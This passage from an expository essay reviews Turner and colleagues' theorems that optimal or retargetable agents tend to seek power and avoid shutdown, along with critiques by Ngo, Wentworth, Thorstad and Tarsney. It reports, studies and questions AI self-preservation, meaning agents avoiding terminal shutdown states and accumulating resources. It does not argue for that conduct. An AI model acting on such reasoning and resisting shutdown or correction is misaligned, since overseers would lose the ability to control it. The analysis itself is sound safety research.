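Swapping the rewards of the cave and the beach turns each goal that favours left into a different goal that favours right, so goals must favour right at least as often as left. The same argument works in larger environments if one action offers a copy of everything another offers. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns every path available after the second action into a path available after the first, with the same timing.

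"Most" has a technical meaning here. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. Ties are ignored, and an even split among the rest is enough. Every member of an orbit counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to choose it as a goal.

Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions, which let them drop the assumption that rewards are independent. The new theorems cover more distributions but make a weaker claim about each. Suppose a designer's distribution usually gives the cave the highest reward. Agents with goals from that distribution will usually go left. This is consistent with the theorems, which imply only that at least as many reassigned versions of the distribution favour right as favour left. When rewards are independent and identically distributed,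 reassigning them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the theorems still give a direct prediction.

### The three main results

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, one of which offers a copy of every path available through the other. If the agent can reach the states beyond these actions only by taking one of them (or an equivalent action), the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, at every discount rate. It also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, provided the agent can't return to its present state after taking the other action.

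In the paper's example, an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right. Each room has two further states that the agent can move between. It can stay in either state on the right but in only one on the left. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, so going right tends to be optimal.

Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run, the limiting case of farsightedness. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and the outcomes in these sets share no states with any other outcome that is strictly best for some goal. Then, for most distributions, the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The theorem covers loops as well as terminal states, but a loop is a copy only of a loop with the same pattern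 of visits.

By Corollary 6.14, if there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, then for any given one of them, the agent is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as to end up there under most distributions. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so if it ends up elsewhere, it has avoided that state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a terminal state. The glade in Turner's 2020 counterexample showed that this needn't hold for less farsighted agents.

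Theorem 6.13 predicts where agents end up, but not how they get there. Predicting their next action requires what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. College and trade school don't form a fork, because both can lead to careers A and B. The theorem implies that agents tend to end up in A or B rather than C, but it can't be used to predict which school they attend first. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply either, since neither school offers a copy of the other's paths with the same timing. Detours like the one in Proposition B.1 therefore remain possible.

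Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that very farsighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partially observable, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimal agents. The result covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses among outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a fixed rearrangement of the parameter makes it favour B whenever it previously favoured A. Ignoring ties, at least half of the parameters in each orbit then make the procedure favour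 B. If n rearrangements work and never produce the same parameter twice, at least n times as many parameters make it favour B as make it favour A. In the table above, the cave's reward can be swapped with either the beach's or the forest's, which accounts for the two-to-one ratio.

The retargetability condition is broad enough to cover procedures that have no goals. Suppose a Pac-Man player has a parameter that can be any whole number from 1 to 6. The player dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise, so it survives for five of the six settings. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

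The tendency also depends on what the parameter controls. Suppose an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and dies unless it goes down. If the parameter assigns rewards to moves, most settings favour one of the other four, and the agent dies. If the parameter instead assigns rewards to later outcomes, most settings favour going down, because survival leaves more outcomes available. Turner and Tadepalli consider the tendency less worrying for agents that can be retargeted only over moves, but such agents are less useful.

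Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods are more retargetable. Many more screens are reachable outside the first room than inside it, so under most reward functions, an agent that could find and reach the best final screen would leave the room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to leave, whatever value the designer gives the items elsewhere. A method that can find a sword in a later room might train an agent to go and get it if the designer swaps the values of the sword and a key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli argued this from the structure of the game and did not test it by training agents with many different rewards.

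Turner and Tadepalli expect useful AI to be retargetable because people will want to direct it to many tasks. This is plausible, but those people will not choose its parameters evenly from an orbit. A method that could train an agent to seize resources might also train one to accept shutdown, and we can't infer from their theorem which of these agents designers will get.

### What reward does in training

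In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the first December post. He still thought the post beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems treat the reward function as a goal that the agent pursues perfectly. In training, reward determines how an algorithm adjusts a neural network. These adjustments change how the network behaves in new situations, but don't ensure that it will try to obtain reward there. So a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may not describe a network trained on that function.

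The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a related objection in an earlier discussion with Turner. He argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation, so it was the wrong model of a capable agent. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in *StarCraft*, but could still predict that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world. Ngo also thought that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never develop anything we would call a goal.

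Turner compared his theory to a physicist's model of a spherical cow, a simplified starting point for working towards realistic cases. He argued that an agent needn't be optimal to notice that staying on serves most goals better than shutting down. Ngo replied that this still assumed the agent had goals of the relevant kind. Training might, for instance, produce agents that follow rules instead of planning for consequences, even if almost every reward function would favour planning.

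Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that not listening had made his work much less impactful. But he still thought the theorems were informative about goals an agent represents internally and plans towards. If so, they could describe a trained agent that had such goals and planned well. Applying them would then require knowing which goals training produces, which the theorems don't address.

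Turner had also conceded in the discussion with Ngo that random goals defined over entire histories of the universe might not produce instrumental convergence. For any behaviour, there is some goal of that kind that makes it optimal. His results depend on goals that assign rewards to states, which is a common way to set up reinforcement learning but a substantial assumption about a trained agent's goals.

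### Resources and the choice of states

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Turner's notion of power was basically correct, but objected that an ordinary MDP treats each state as indivisible. Such a model can show that one state leads to more futures than another, but not what money, energy or territory contributes. For example, players in a real-time strategy game can build and lose thousands of units, but the long-run outcome depends mainly on a few stocks of resources. Wentworth proposed looking for such bottlenecks, where distant events depend on only a few things nearby. Agents that want to influence distant events will compete to control those things.

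Turner replied that Wentworth was right. He compared his theorems to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which constrain the internal structure of a finite group given its number of elements. His own theorems predict power-seeking given certain facts about an environment's graph, but someone still has to discover those facts. He added that some agents have no reason to care about a particular resource, so a better theory would identify which kinds of goals lead to which kinds of control.

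In his rewritten post, Turner suggested a way to do without a full graph of the world. He argued that if a single state represents deactivation, no reasonable model would have most agents agree to it. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Inside, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available outside, and Proposition 6.9 implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

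One could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states. Thorstad finds this reply more plausible, but points out that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument, which treats the rewards of any two states as interchangeable.

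Proposition 6.9 still applies to Dreamland as Thorstad describes it, but the example undermines using a diagram to predict how real machines will behave. The outside world may well contain more differences that matter to a typical goal than a computer counting sheep does. That would be a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, but it is a claim about what agents value, and counting the states in a model can't establish it.

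### Options that power cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs, and allows any utility function over final outcomes instead of discounted reward. An agent's power consists of the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A random utility function represents ignorance of the agent's goals. Tarsney assumes that every reassignment of utilities among outcomes is equally likely, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

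If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so. Tarsney applies this to survival, on the idealised assumption that a surviving agent could do nothing and so produce the same lottery as if it had died. The results also apply to free information, because an agent can always ignore it. These simple results, unlike Turner's, do not require rewards that add up over time.

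Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so neither condition will often hold exactly. Tarsney also considers a looser comparison, closer to Turner's orbits, in which one choice confers more power than another if it offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries plus additional ones. This guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to take that choice as the other. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Compared with going up, both of these lotteries shift probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so the agent goes down exactly when it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. The extra option benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway, so the two directions remain equally likely.

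Tarsney proves that no convergent notion of power can rank every pair of options. The college story shows how this can happen. If only the final career matters, trade school offers everything college does, plus career C. Agents that want A or B are indifferent between the schools, and if they choose at random, two thirds of all agents go to trade school. But if arriving late counts as a different outcome, college offers A and B on time, while trade school offers C on time and A and B late. Neither set of outcomes includes the other, so we can't rank the schools by inclusion.

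Tarsney expects power to be a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any lottery would have every option available from any weaker position, so comparing different sets of options would no longer be difficult. This is also the situation that most worries people about advanced AI. Tarsney's result gives that worry some support, but only for agents that have such an opportunity and whose goals we can reasonably treat as random.

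### From keeping options to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim than the usual statement of instrumental convergence. It has to show that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Power can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

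Turner's theorems are far from proving this stronger claim. They concern a single agent, and POWER doesn't measure its control over people. An agent could seek POWER to save whales. Thorstad also notes that resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people might fail to stop an agent already trying to disempower them, and doesn't show that an agent would try to do so. The conjecture about resources would help fill this gap, but Turner and colleagues offered little argument for it.

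Thorstad thinks informal arguments don't fill the gap either. He accepts that training can give an AI slightly wrong goals, but sees no good reason to expect errors large enough for it to accept human disempowerment. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise an obviously terrible plan, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable agent would act on a long task, where the harm might be less obvious.

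His objection to orbits is more fundamental. In the two-room example, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most reassignments of these values would have led it to do something else. The reassignments matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues prove nothing about how training distributes goals, so "most" in their theorems doesn't give a probability that a trained AI will resist shutdown.

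Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote in the 2020 version that they did not expect anyone to build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. But they argued that if random reward functions often lead agents to resist shutdown, designers should have a specific reason to believe that their own won't. Turner compared this to learning that typing random strings usually makes your computer explode. You wouldn't type your thesis until you understood why. This is a fair argument for caution when designers know little about the goals their training produces, but it weakens as they learn more.
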